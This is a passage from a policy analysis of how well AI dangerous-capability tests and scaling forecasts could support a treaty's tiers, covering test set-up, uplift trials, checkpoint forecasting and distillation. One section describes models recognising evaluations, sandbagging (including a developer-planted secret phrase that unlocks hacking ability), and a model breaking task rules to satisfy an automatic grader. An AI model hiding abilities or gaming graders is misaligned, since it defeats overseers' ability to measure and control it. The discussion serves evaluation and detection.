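None of the exercises had several laboratories independently measure the same dangerous ability in a leading model, which is what a treaty would require. The first exercise is still encouraging, since technical staff who met weekly closed most of an accidental gap within about two months. American and Chinese testers would find this harder, because to debug a test of whether a model can help with pathogens, they would have to show each other the questions and the model's answers.

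### How far the set-up moves a score

Changing the set-up of the hacking tests had less effect than one might expect. One model's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when they included a worked example. But when Seah and colleagues analysed all the runs together, neither the instructions nor the removal of a single tool had a clear effect. The agents mostly found workarounds for missing tools. Without the tool for running Python programs, for example, they started Python from the command line. Higher temperatures worsened one model's performance and made little difference to the other's.

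Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also produced almost no extra successes, but stronger models kept improving at the simulated corporate attack when they had ten times the tokens. A limit written into a treaty would therefore be more than enough for some models and too low for stronger ones. UK AISI advises finding the point where extra tokens stop helping and setting the limit beyond it. It also reports that the two models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the test setup may have caused some of the failures.

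Testers also have to be sure which version of a model they are testing. NAAIMES points out that companies hosting the same model may serve versions with materially different abilities, because some compress the weights to save money. Epoch AI found two versions circulating under the name Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one from April 2026. Inspectors could compare the model file's fingerprint with the declared one, but only if they had access to the file.

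The third exercise did not vary fine-tuning. A public model may refuse to answer questions about pathogens, and its low score then reflects those refusals more than its knowledge. Anthropic tests each model with and without the training that makes it refuse, and reports the higher score. An outside laboratory with access only to the public version could not repeat this comparison.

Even with full access to a model, a test shows only the minimum it can do. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, it found that models given more time and tokens, along with eight scored reports from earlier attempts, improved on nearly every measure of an RNA sequence design task. The company adds that getting a model's best scientific work usually takes expertise in both the science and the model, and often several attempts. A government with more expert staff would therefore find more danger in the same model, including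 when the model belongs to a rival.

Careful elicitation also uses up questions. Testers who adjust their instructions until the score stops rising may only be fitting them to the quirks of the test. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. On a 198-question test, that leaves about 50 questions. The standard error for the model with a true score of 62% then doubles to about 7 points, and the trigger for a 60% line would have to drop to about 49%. Measuring a model's best performance precisely takes far more questions than most specialised tests have.

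### Models that recognise tests or hide what they can do

A model may behave differently if something in a task suggests a test. Sometimes the model mentions this in its written reasoning, where testers can find it. NAAIMES warns that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, like its other recent models, often showed signs of recognising tests and of reasoning about how a grader would mark its work. Recognising a test matters most when the test measures what a model tends to do. It is harmless in a test of capability as long as the model still tries its best.

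Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the more serious problem for a capability list. A developer could train a model to fail hacking tasks unless the instructions contain a secret phrase. A model with goals of its own might also fail on purpose if it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers can briefly fine-tune the model on correct solutions and check whether its score rises more than such brief training should produce. They can also compare the model with copies saved earlier in training, or check whether its score is far below what its other abilities would predict. These methods can expose sandbagging, but a model that passes them may still have underperformed deliberately.

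A stronger model can score lower than a weaker one without deliberately underperforming. On a long virology task where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the weaker Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic attributed the lower score to Mythos 5 giving shorter answers and skipping small steps that earn marks, not to a real loss of ability. An inspector who relied on the score alone would have put the stronger model in the lower tier, and a developer could get the same result on purpose by training its model to be brief.

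Scores can also be too high. In one programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 often broke the rules of the task to make its program faster, and the automatic grader accepted these programs. Anthropic concluded that two versions of the test were partly measuring the model's willingness to disobey instructions.

### When tests become too easy

Tests of dangerous abilities become less informative as models improve, just as general benchmarks do. Anthropic had a set of AI research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule out a model's being able to replace a junior researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. By the time of Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most of the company's automated tests in this area could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into such a replacement within three months (Anthropic). Their opinion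 may well have been better evidence than the tests. But another laboratory can't reproduce a survey of Anthropic's staff, and a government is unlikely to let a rival's employees decide their own product's tier.

METR's time horizon is an attempt to get around this problem. It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. There is no maximum score, and hours are easier to understand than points on an index. But the measure still depends on having long enough tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in the collection, testers know that its horizon is longer than most of those tasks, but they can hardly tell whether it is two days or two weeks. Longer tasks are expensive because somebody has to write them and skilled people have to spend days attempting them. The estimate therefore becomes least certain for the strongest models, and a treaty's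 strictest tiers would depend on those estimates.

### A line finer than the instrument

The most direct test for a biology tier is an uplift trial, in which some people do a task with the model and others do it with only the internet. Such trials are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) examined seven leading companies and found that only Anthropic had reported one.

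In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders marked it. Before the trial of Opus 4.5, the company registered two results that would be an important warning sign: an average score more than twice that of the group with only internet access, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. A critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the whole procedure. Average scores were 1.82 times the internet-only group's with Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5.

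The text gives no confidence interval for either ratio. Ten people used Opus 4.5 and eleven were in its comparison group. The average score with the model was 0.668, so the comparison group's average must have been about 0.34. Suppose individual scores in each group had a standard deviation of 0.15, a figure chosen only for illustration. The 95% interval for the ratio would then run from about 1.5 to 2.6. To show with reasonable confidence that a ratio of 1.97 was really below 2, Anthropic would have needed nearly 3,000 biologists in each group.

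The trials also gave participants different amounts of time, two days for Opus 4 and four for Opus 4.5. Anthropic rightly compared each group with its own controls, but a model might still help more when people are short of time. Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6 also gives the average score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61 rather than 0.668. If the control group's average stayed the same, the uplift would fall from 1.97 to about 1.80, slightly below the Opus 4 figure.

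Anthropic then stopped using the twofold threshold in this trial and tightened the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It said the stricter threshold better reflects the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

| Model | People using it | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Line at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | Below 4.5 |
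| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | Below 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | Below 1.8 |

The newer Opus model did worse than the older one, perhaps because its users had one day less. Mythos Preview would have crossed the original threshold but fell far short of the new one. Changing the threshold may have been scientifically sound, since one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol. But if a treaty had used this trial, a developer would have changed the threshold about two months before its own model would have crossed the original one.

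This does not mean that Anthropic misjudged the models. It used the trial alongside expert interviews and other tests, and called the original thresholds highly conservative. The trial was precise enough to show that Opus 4.5 helped a good deal more than Sonnet 3.7, which had multiplied scores by only 1.32, but not to distinguish a multiplier of 1.97 from one of 2.

A larger trial can support a capability threshold if the threshold is coarse enough. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. For each hazard, one group worked without the model, one worked with it, and one planned without it and then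 revised the plan with it. Stelling and colleagues had criticised a company framework for not specifying how much uplift counts as "material". Gupta and colleagues required in advance that the improvement be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. In repeat tests after Amazon changed the training and the filters, the model no longer produced plans that met it.

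The study shows how much effort decent precision takes. It invited more than 7,000 people and recruited dozens of experts, but each group for each hazard still had only 35 to 49 people. Its rule also favors the developer when results are uncertain. If a model's true effect were exactly 10% of the scale, about half of all trials would measure less than that by chance, and requiring the same result for new and revised plans makes missing the effect even more likely. A company that wanted a clean result under this rule could run a smaller trial, because small trials rarely reach statistical significance.

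### Whether the tests track the danger

Gupta and colleagues could not let anyone carry out the plans, so the experts had to guess which would work. Anthropic similarly warns that a written protocol may be a poor guide to what people achieve in a laboratory. Two testing laboratories could therefore agree on a model's score and both be wrong about how dangerous it is. Jackson and colleagues report that there is still no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, so there is no accepted method for turning a score into a probability of harm.

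Some tests turn out to be flawed after people have relied on them. Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass the lower warning thresholds on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks. Two months later, the company dropped the tasks from its report on Mythos Preview because of concerns about how they were specified and scored. It said the tasks had played only a small part in its earlier decisions, but a treaty might have relied on them heavily.

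Close cases depend on judgement. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of its threshold for new biological weapons. In one exercise, general biologists using the model did better than specialists in the relevant field, which suggested that it could replace rare expertise. But it rarely produced original ideas and seldom challenged a user's bad plan. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. Another panel could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, even if the measurements had been more precise.

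### What better rules could fix

People who think measurement is already good enough for a treaty can point out that most cases are not close. On the Virology Capabilities Test, human experts averaged 22.1%, while Anthropic's leading models of 2026 scored between 47% and 57%. Changing the instructions or token limits is unlikely to close a gap that large. Broad tiers would also leave fewer models near a line between tiers. If scores are spread evenly over a range of 60 points and each is uncertain by 6 points either way, a single line leaves the tier of a fifth of the models in doubt, while five evenly spaced lines leave every model's tier in doubt.

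Agreed protocols would help too. NAAIMES recommends that testers write down and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. The institutes have also agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat a test and that results need estimates of uncertainty, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But the NAAIMES guidance covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out uplift trials, attempts to break safeguards, and most of the special problems of testing agents, which matter most for a treaty's stricter tiers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

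Hidden questions are a further safeguard. Vanschoren describes a safety benchmark that mixes public and private questions to prevent gaming. But if two rival governments each keep their own hidden set, their scores will again be subject to sampling error because the questions differ. With 198 questions each, two honest laboratories testing the same model would get scores more than five percentage points apart about three times in ten, even if they did everything else identically. A shared set would avoid this, but both governments would have to trust whoever keeps it.

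The remaining option is to treat a model as over the threshold whenever testing can't rule that out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. This reverses the incentive in Amazon's trial, because a developer that wants to avoid the duties has to pay for a better test. It also makes sandbagging less rewarding if an unexplained low score counts as doubt. However, the list could fill with harmless models, because fewer developers will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities as general ability rises. States would tolerate that only if the duties were fairly light.

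### Which duties each level of precision can support

| What testers can establish | What it could justify |
|---|---|
| A score that may be off by 5 to 10 points | Declaring the model and testing it further |
| A result that leaves real doubt about a listed hazard | Guarding the weights for a limited period, with a right to retest |
| A wide margin over the line, confirmed by a second laboratory under an agreed protocol | Lasting duties to guard the weights, restrict access and accept inspections |
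| A dangerous task that the model completes repeatedly in front of both sides | A ban on release |
| A small difference, such as 1.97 against 2 | Nothing by itself |

Current methods are good enough for the declaration duty. They probably also support a temporary duty to guard the weights, if the guard band is set cautiously. Wide margins are already common on written tests, but not on the trials and agent tests that come closest to real harm, so the lasting duties would have to wait for protocols that don't exist yet.

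A ban on release needs a different kind of evidence. Hacking tests provide it best, because both governments can watch whether a model breaks into the test network. They cannot watch a user make a pathogen with a model's help, so for biology a treaty would have to either ban releases based on expert judgement or settle for guarding model weights and vetting users. The second option seems easier to defend to a government that disagrees.

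## Whether a model's tier can be known before it is trained

Even a perfectly reproducible test comes late if inspectors can only run it on a finished model, because somebody may already have stolen the model or put it to use. This is a reason for a treaty to require developers to declare a model's likely tier before they train it. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use, but it is much harder for them to predict what the model will be able to do.

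### Advance declarations for chemicals and for AI

The CWC already requires states to declare some activities before they happen. Under Part VII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare how much of each chemical it expects a Schedule 2 plant site to produce, process or consume in the coming year, when it expects this to happen, and for what purpose. The state must also declare any additional activities planned later. OPCW (2020) gives an earlier deadline for Schedule 1 facilities.

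| Rule | What the declaration covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CWC, Schedule 1 | Planned activities at declared facilities | 90 days before the year begins |
| CWC, Schedules 2 and 3 | Expected activities at plant sites | 60 days before the year begins |
| CWC, Schedule 2 | Activities planned after the annual declaration | 5 days before they begin |
| EU AI Act | A model whose training compute passes 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after the provider knows that it will |

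The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 38 states that submitted their declarations for 2026 on time, including the United States, China and Russia. It doesn't show how many of the other 155 members were late, since a state without such plants has nothing to declare.

The EU's notification deadline depends on when the provider knows its model will reach the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, because they have to plan and reserve the chips by then. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep checking during training. But the rule doesn't require providers to notify the Commission before training, so a provider could start a run and notify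 the Commission the following week. A treaty would do better to copy the CWC's five-day rule and set a deadline before the run begins. An annual declaration would suit AI less well, because plans a developer made in November may be out of date by spring.

Neither system requires a forecast of how dangerous something will be. A chemical plant's manager knows from the recipe which molecule it will produce. The EU requires only a compute figure. However, a provider that contests its model's classification should include any benchmark results it has or expects, and the European Commission accepts forecasts "based on scaling analyses". Developers therefore already have a legal use for such forecasts and a reason to predict low capability.

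### Why loss is easier to predict than ability

The scaling laws that developers fit to small training runs and extend to large ones usually predict a model's loss, or its error in predicting text. A common version is

loss = c ÷ C^γ + h

where C is the training compute and the other three numbers come from the small runs. The constant h is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If γ is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 21%.

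A model's loss can be forecast very accurately before it is trained. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 small runs from Delphi, an open series of language models that share one training recipe, to predict the loss of a run with 333 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. The error was 0.032 nats (the usual unit of loss), equivalent to an error of about 3% in the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token. Over seven larger runs, the new method's average error was 0.009 nats, compared with 0.149 for an ordinary scaling law.

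Loss is an average over all kinds of text, though, and a treaty concerns a few specific skills. Models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on particular tasks, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, so it picks the right one. A larger model gives them 20% and 22%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

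On a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log-probability of the right answer was closely correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other available answers, the share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

On long tasks, steady improvement in a model's skill can look like almost no progress followed by a sudden jump if evaluators count only completed tasks. For example, if an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds or fails independently, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9³²). At 98% per step, it completes about 52%.

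Researchers disagree about how common such surprises are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On others, scores jumped, showed no trend or got worse as models improved. One common-sense test followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but an irregular one in another's, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other settings. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a scaling law based directly on training compute.

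These results are compatible if the scaling law holds only while the training method and the test stay the same. A company that keeps its methods fixed can then forecast its own next model's performance fairly well, but an outsider comparing several companies cannot. This is awkward for inspectors, because they would depend on the developer for the best forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts have become

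In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed an early way to handle the differences between companies. They assumed that model families share a few underlying abilities and differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Using simple benchmarks to measure these abilities, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from much weaker models. Predictions from compute alone were less accurate.

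The JRC's capability score comes from this method, which has a drawback for advance declarations. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method gives little information about a new model family until someone has tested models from it. Hobbhahn and colleagues still called predicting capability from scaling laws "elusive" in 2025.

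Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods by fitting them to older models and checking them against newer ones. The best method predicted a general capability score from the release date, then predicted the benchmark result from that score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when compute replaced the date, probably because the date also reflects better training methods. A treaty that forecast tiers from compute would have to keep updating its formula as training methods improved.

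A newer method deals with tests on which small models score zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the small models part of the answer. With half the words of a worked solution visible, Delphi models trained with only 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7% on school maths problems. Without hints, scores stayed near zero up to about 10²² operations. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

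accuracy = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They fit the formula to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large run.

Researchers forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points, using runs of at most 10²⁰ operations and hints from a stronger model that steered the answers. An ordinary scaling law gave a forecast 13 points too low. This accuracy required several small runs of each size. With the single runs originally available for most sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

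| Source | What it forecast | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, best method | Six general benchmarks for later leading models | 8.2 (root mean square) |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, ordinary scaling law | Maths and expert-level questions for larger models in the same family | 21 (median) |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | The same | 4.3 (median) |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) | 66 tasks, using scores from earlier in training | 2.0 (mean) |

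The errors aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the distances differ. An error of 4 or 5 points would be good enough for broad tiers if forecasts of dangerous abilities were as accurate, but nobody has shown that they are. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try safety tests. They suggest that for agents, a hint could consist of part of a successful attempt, which the model would then finish. This should work for hacking, where testers already have complete simulated attacks. For biology, somebody would have to write, and then guard, a correct protocol for something dangerous.

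*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating harmful uplift from public benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials on people. Very few such trials exist. Before training, the benchmark scores would also have to be forecast, so errors in the forecast would add to errors in the formula.

A treaty could at least require a pilot run large enough to support a useful forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that, on the benchmark it studied, forecasts are useful if they include models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that means a pilot of about 10²⁴, which would cost around $700,000 at the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

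### Changes after the main training run

These forecasts mostly cover pre-training. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can change scores substantially while pre-training compute stays the same.

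Progress in reinforcement learning is partly predictable once training is under way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that progress follows an S-shaped curve if roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours are left out. The paper measures progress on new problems of the same kind as those in training, so a developer could use such a curve to forecast how good a model will get at maths, but not whether the maths training will also make it better at hacking.

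The tools and computing time a model is given when it is used can matter even more. With a simple set-up, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fix about 33% of the software faults in a benchmark, while the best public set-up for the same model reached 62.2%. That gap is more than three times the typical error of their best forecasting method. For January 2026 they forecast 54% with little effort to draw out a model's abilities and 87% with a lot, and warned that even this might be too low because they had left out recent advances in the use of computing time when a model runs.

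A developer should state in its advance declaration which tools and token budget it assumes, and update the declaration before reinforcement learning starts. The EU's guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts as work on the same model. Under a similar treaty rule, a developer could not escape its declaration by renaming the fine-tuned version. Some models will still change tier after release, however good the forecasts become, because no declaration can account for tools invented later.

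### Ranges, checkpoints and provisional tiers

Developers could declare a range of tiers before training. Suppose a stricter tier starts at 60% on some test and a developer forecasts 50%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the finished model has an 11% chance of reaching the stricter tier. A treaty could make developers list every tier with at least a 5% chance, so this developer would have to list both. Developers would be tempted to understate their uncertainty, so inspectors should keep a record of past forecasts and widen the range for any company whose forecasts are repeatedly too low. Inspectors could also compare each forecast with the best scores that models with similar compute have reached, the kind of upper limit that *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates.

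Testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, leaves less to forecast than testing a pilot run. A pilot run may use a hundredth of the final compute, whereas a checkpoint from halfway through training has used half. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 forecast the rest of training runs from their first 20%. In one example, with a tiny model, the average error was 0.58 when Claude had only the training curve and 0.045 when it also had the run's settings. A single example is weak evidence, but it suggests that inspectors should ask for the settings as well as the curve.

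The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's voluntary code of practice treats evaluations as part of a model's whole life cycle, and the law firm Kennedys describes lighter tests at set trigger points. A developer framework on METR's website (2025) adds safety margins and estimates of when models may reach higher risk tiers.

Checkpoint tests can still mislead. A half-trained model tends to continue a text instead of following instructions, so testers would have to fine-tune a copy to judge it fairly. Abilities can also appear suddenly between tests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, but some runs differ substantially.

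Provisional listing deals with the remaining uncertainty. From the first day of training, the developer would protect the weights and limit their internal use as required by the strictest tier in its declared range. The developer would lose some money and convenience if the finished model tested lower, but if a treaty started with the lower tier, the weights might already have been stolen by the time tests placed the model higher. Rules on release can wait for the final tests, since there is nothing to release before then.

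The last safeguard is a duty to stop training and declare again when a checkpoint tests above the declared range. Developers would want to avoid this duty more than any other safeguard, so the treaty should fix the test dates in advance and have inspectors attend.

### A run that tests higher than declared

Suppose a treaty asks only for a best guess of a model's tier, and its strictest tier, Tier 1, covers models that complete a 32-step simulated attack in at least half of their attempts. A company plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. Based on pilot runs, it expects the finished model to get each step right 96.3% of the time, and so to complete the attack in 30% of attempts. It therefore declares the model Tier 2, the middle tier.

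| Day | Compute used | Attacks completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 3 of 60 (5%) | In line with the forecast |
| 50 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 33 of 60 (55%) | Above the Tier 1 line |

A 55% completion rate corresponds to about 98.1% success per step, so the company's per-step forecast was less than two points too low. With 60 attempts, the true completion rate could still be slightly below half. But the model still has half its pre-training and all its reinforcement learning to go, so the sensible course is to stop training, treat it as Tier 1 and let inspectors repeat the test.

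If the run costs $70 million, each idle day costs at most $700,000, and less if the chips can do other work. A five-day stop would cost at most 5% of the budget, which seems tolerable. Cancelling the rest of the run would not return the company to Tier 2, because the copy from day 50 is already above the Tier 2 limit. The company would have to delete that copy and any earlier ones that also test above the limit, or move the whole project to an approved Tier 1 site.

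Moving is the weak point because Tier 1 weights would have spent days or weeks in a building secured for Tier 2. Forecasting a range would probably have prevented this. If the company's forecasts were typically off by one point per step, the chance of reaching Tier 1 was already about 6% at the start. The 5% rule would then have required the company to list both tiers and train at the stricter site from the beginning.

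## Models that reach a listed capability with little compute

Under a compute list, a developer whose training run stays below the threshold does not have to make an advance declaration, even if the finished model belongs in a strict tier. A developer can build such a model by using better algorithms and data, training on a stronger model's answers, fine-tuning weights that somebody else has published, or giving a finished model more computing time. Most real cases combine several of these methods.

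### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models, found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁵ ÷ 3²).

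That study covered only pre-training, and most newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line for each level. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year. A weighted average gives 60-fold, but the weights are based on the author's judgement.

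The sceptical essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers only changes to the learning algorithm. It estimates that those made since 2018, excluding the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, have together brought less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10²⁵ now | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
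|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, learning algorithm only | 1.3× | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6× | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.9 × 10²² | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted | 60× | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

States could review a compute threshold every year or two if the threefold figure is right. But if the 60-fold figure is right, the threshold would be badly out of date before they could finish even an uncontested change under the chemical treaty's procedure.

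The high estimates rest on very little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Epoch AI gives this example as a warning. It also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that one of its author's estimates could be up to nine times too fast because it assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time.

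### What the gains come from

A larger dispute is whether the algorithms have improved that much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained old and new designs at small scale. The Transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using one old invention, the Transformer, at ever larger scale. The paper estimates that for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with about 22,000-fold in the standard estimate.

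A run of 10²⁴ operations is small only next to the largest ones. It is a hundred million times larger than the runs for which the paper finds modest gains from better algorithms, so that finding doesn't show that small developers gain little from them. The paper's figures for large runs are extrapolations, because its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations.

Better data probably explains much of the rest. The sceptical essay's example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 from 2019. Training it costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the figure of about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning the software to the chips, and 8 to better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, so the compute requirement fell about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. That is well below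 the usual estimates, but it comes from one rough comparison with a very weak model.

A compute threshold fails in the same way whether better algorithms or better data reduced the compute a model needs, but the cause affects what a treaty could do about it. MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research would slow the development of new algorithms. It would do less to limit improvements in data, and almost nothing to limit the use of data generated by a stronger model that people can already use.

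### Strong models below 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek-R1 made this problem famous in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts its training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, the model it came close to matching. Later models have followed the same pattern. These are Epoch AI's estimates, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score |
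|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Less than six months after GPT-5 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which used about an eleventh of the training compute and scored within two points of GPT-5, a difference well within the uncertainty of the scores. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, even though GPT-4 scored 22 points lower.

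The comparison may overstate the capability of the models trained with less compute, since developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. The figures are also already old. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for it or for most other leading models of 2026, so an inspector relying on public information could not tell whether these models are above the threshold.

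### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, usually called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves its answers and working, and fine-tunes the student to produce similar text. The practice is common and mostly legitimate, because companies distil their own large models to make cheaper versions.

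DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models that Alibaba had already published, as the students. Epoch AI lists the results on competition maths (AIME and MATH) and science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
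| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active weights are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more in total.)

About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training the 32-billion-weight student on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of thumb (6 × weights × tokens). Sixteen H100 chips at full speed could do that in around 13 hours. The total is less than a tenth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest compute list. The student depends on an expensive base model, but somebody else has already paid to train that model and released it for free.

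The table also shows the limits of distillation. The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA and AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. It guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad set of skills by several times, but less than tenfold, and by far more for a narrow skill. This is a problem for a treaty that lists hazardous capabilities, because a model built for hacking does not need broad knowledge.

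### The accusations of 2026

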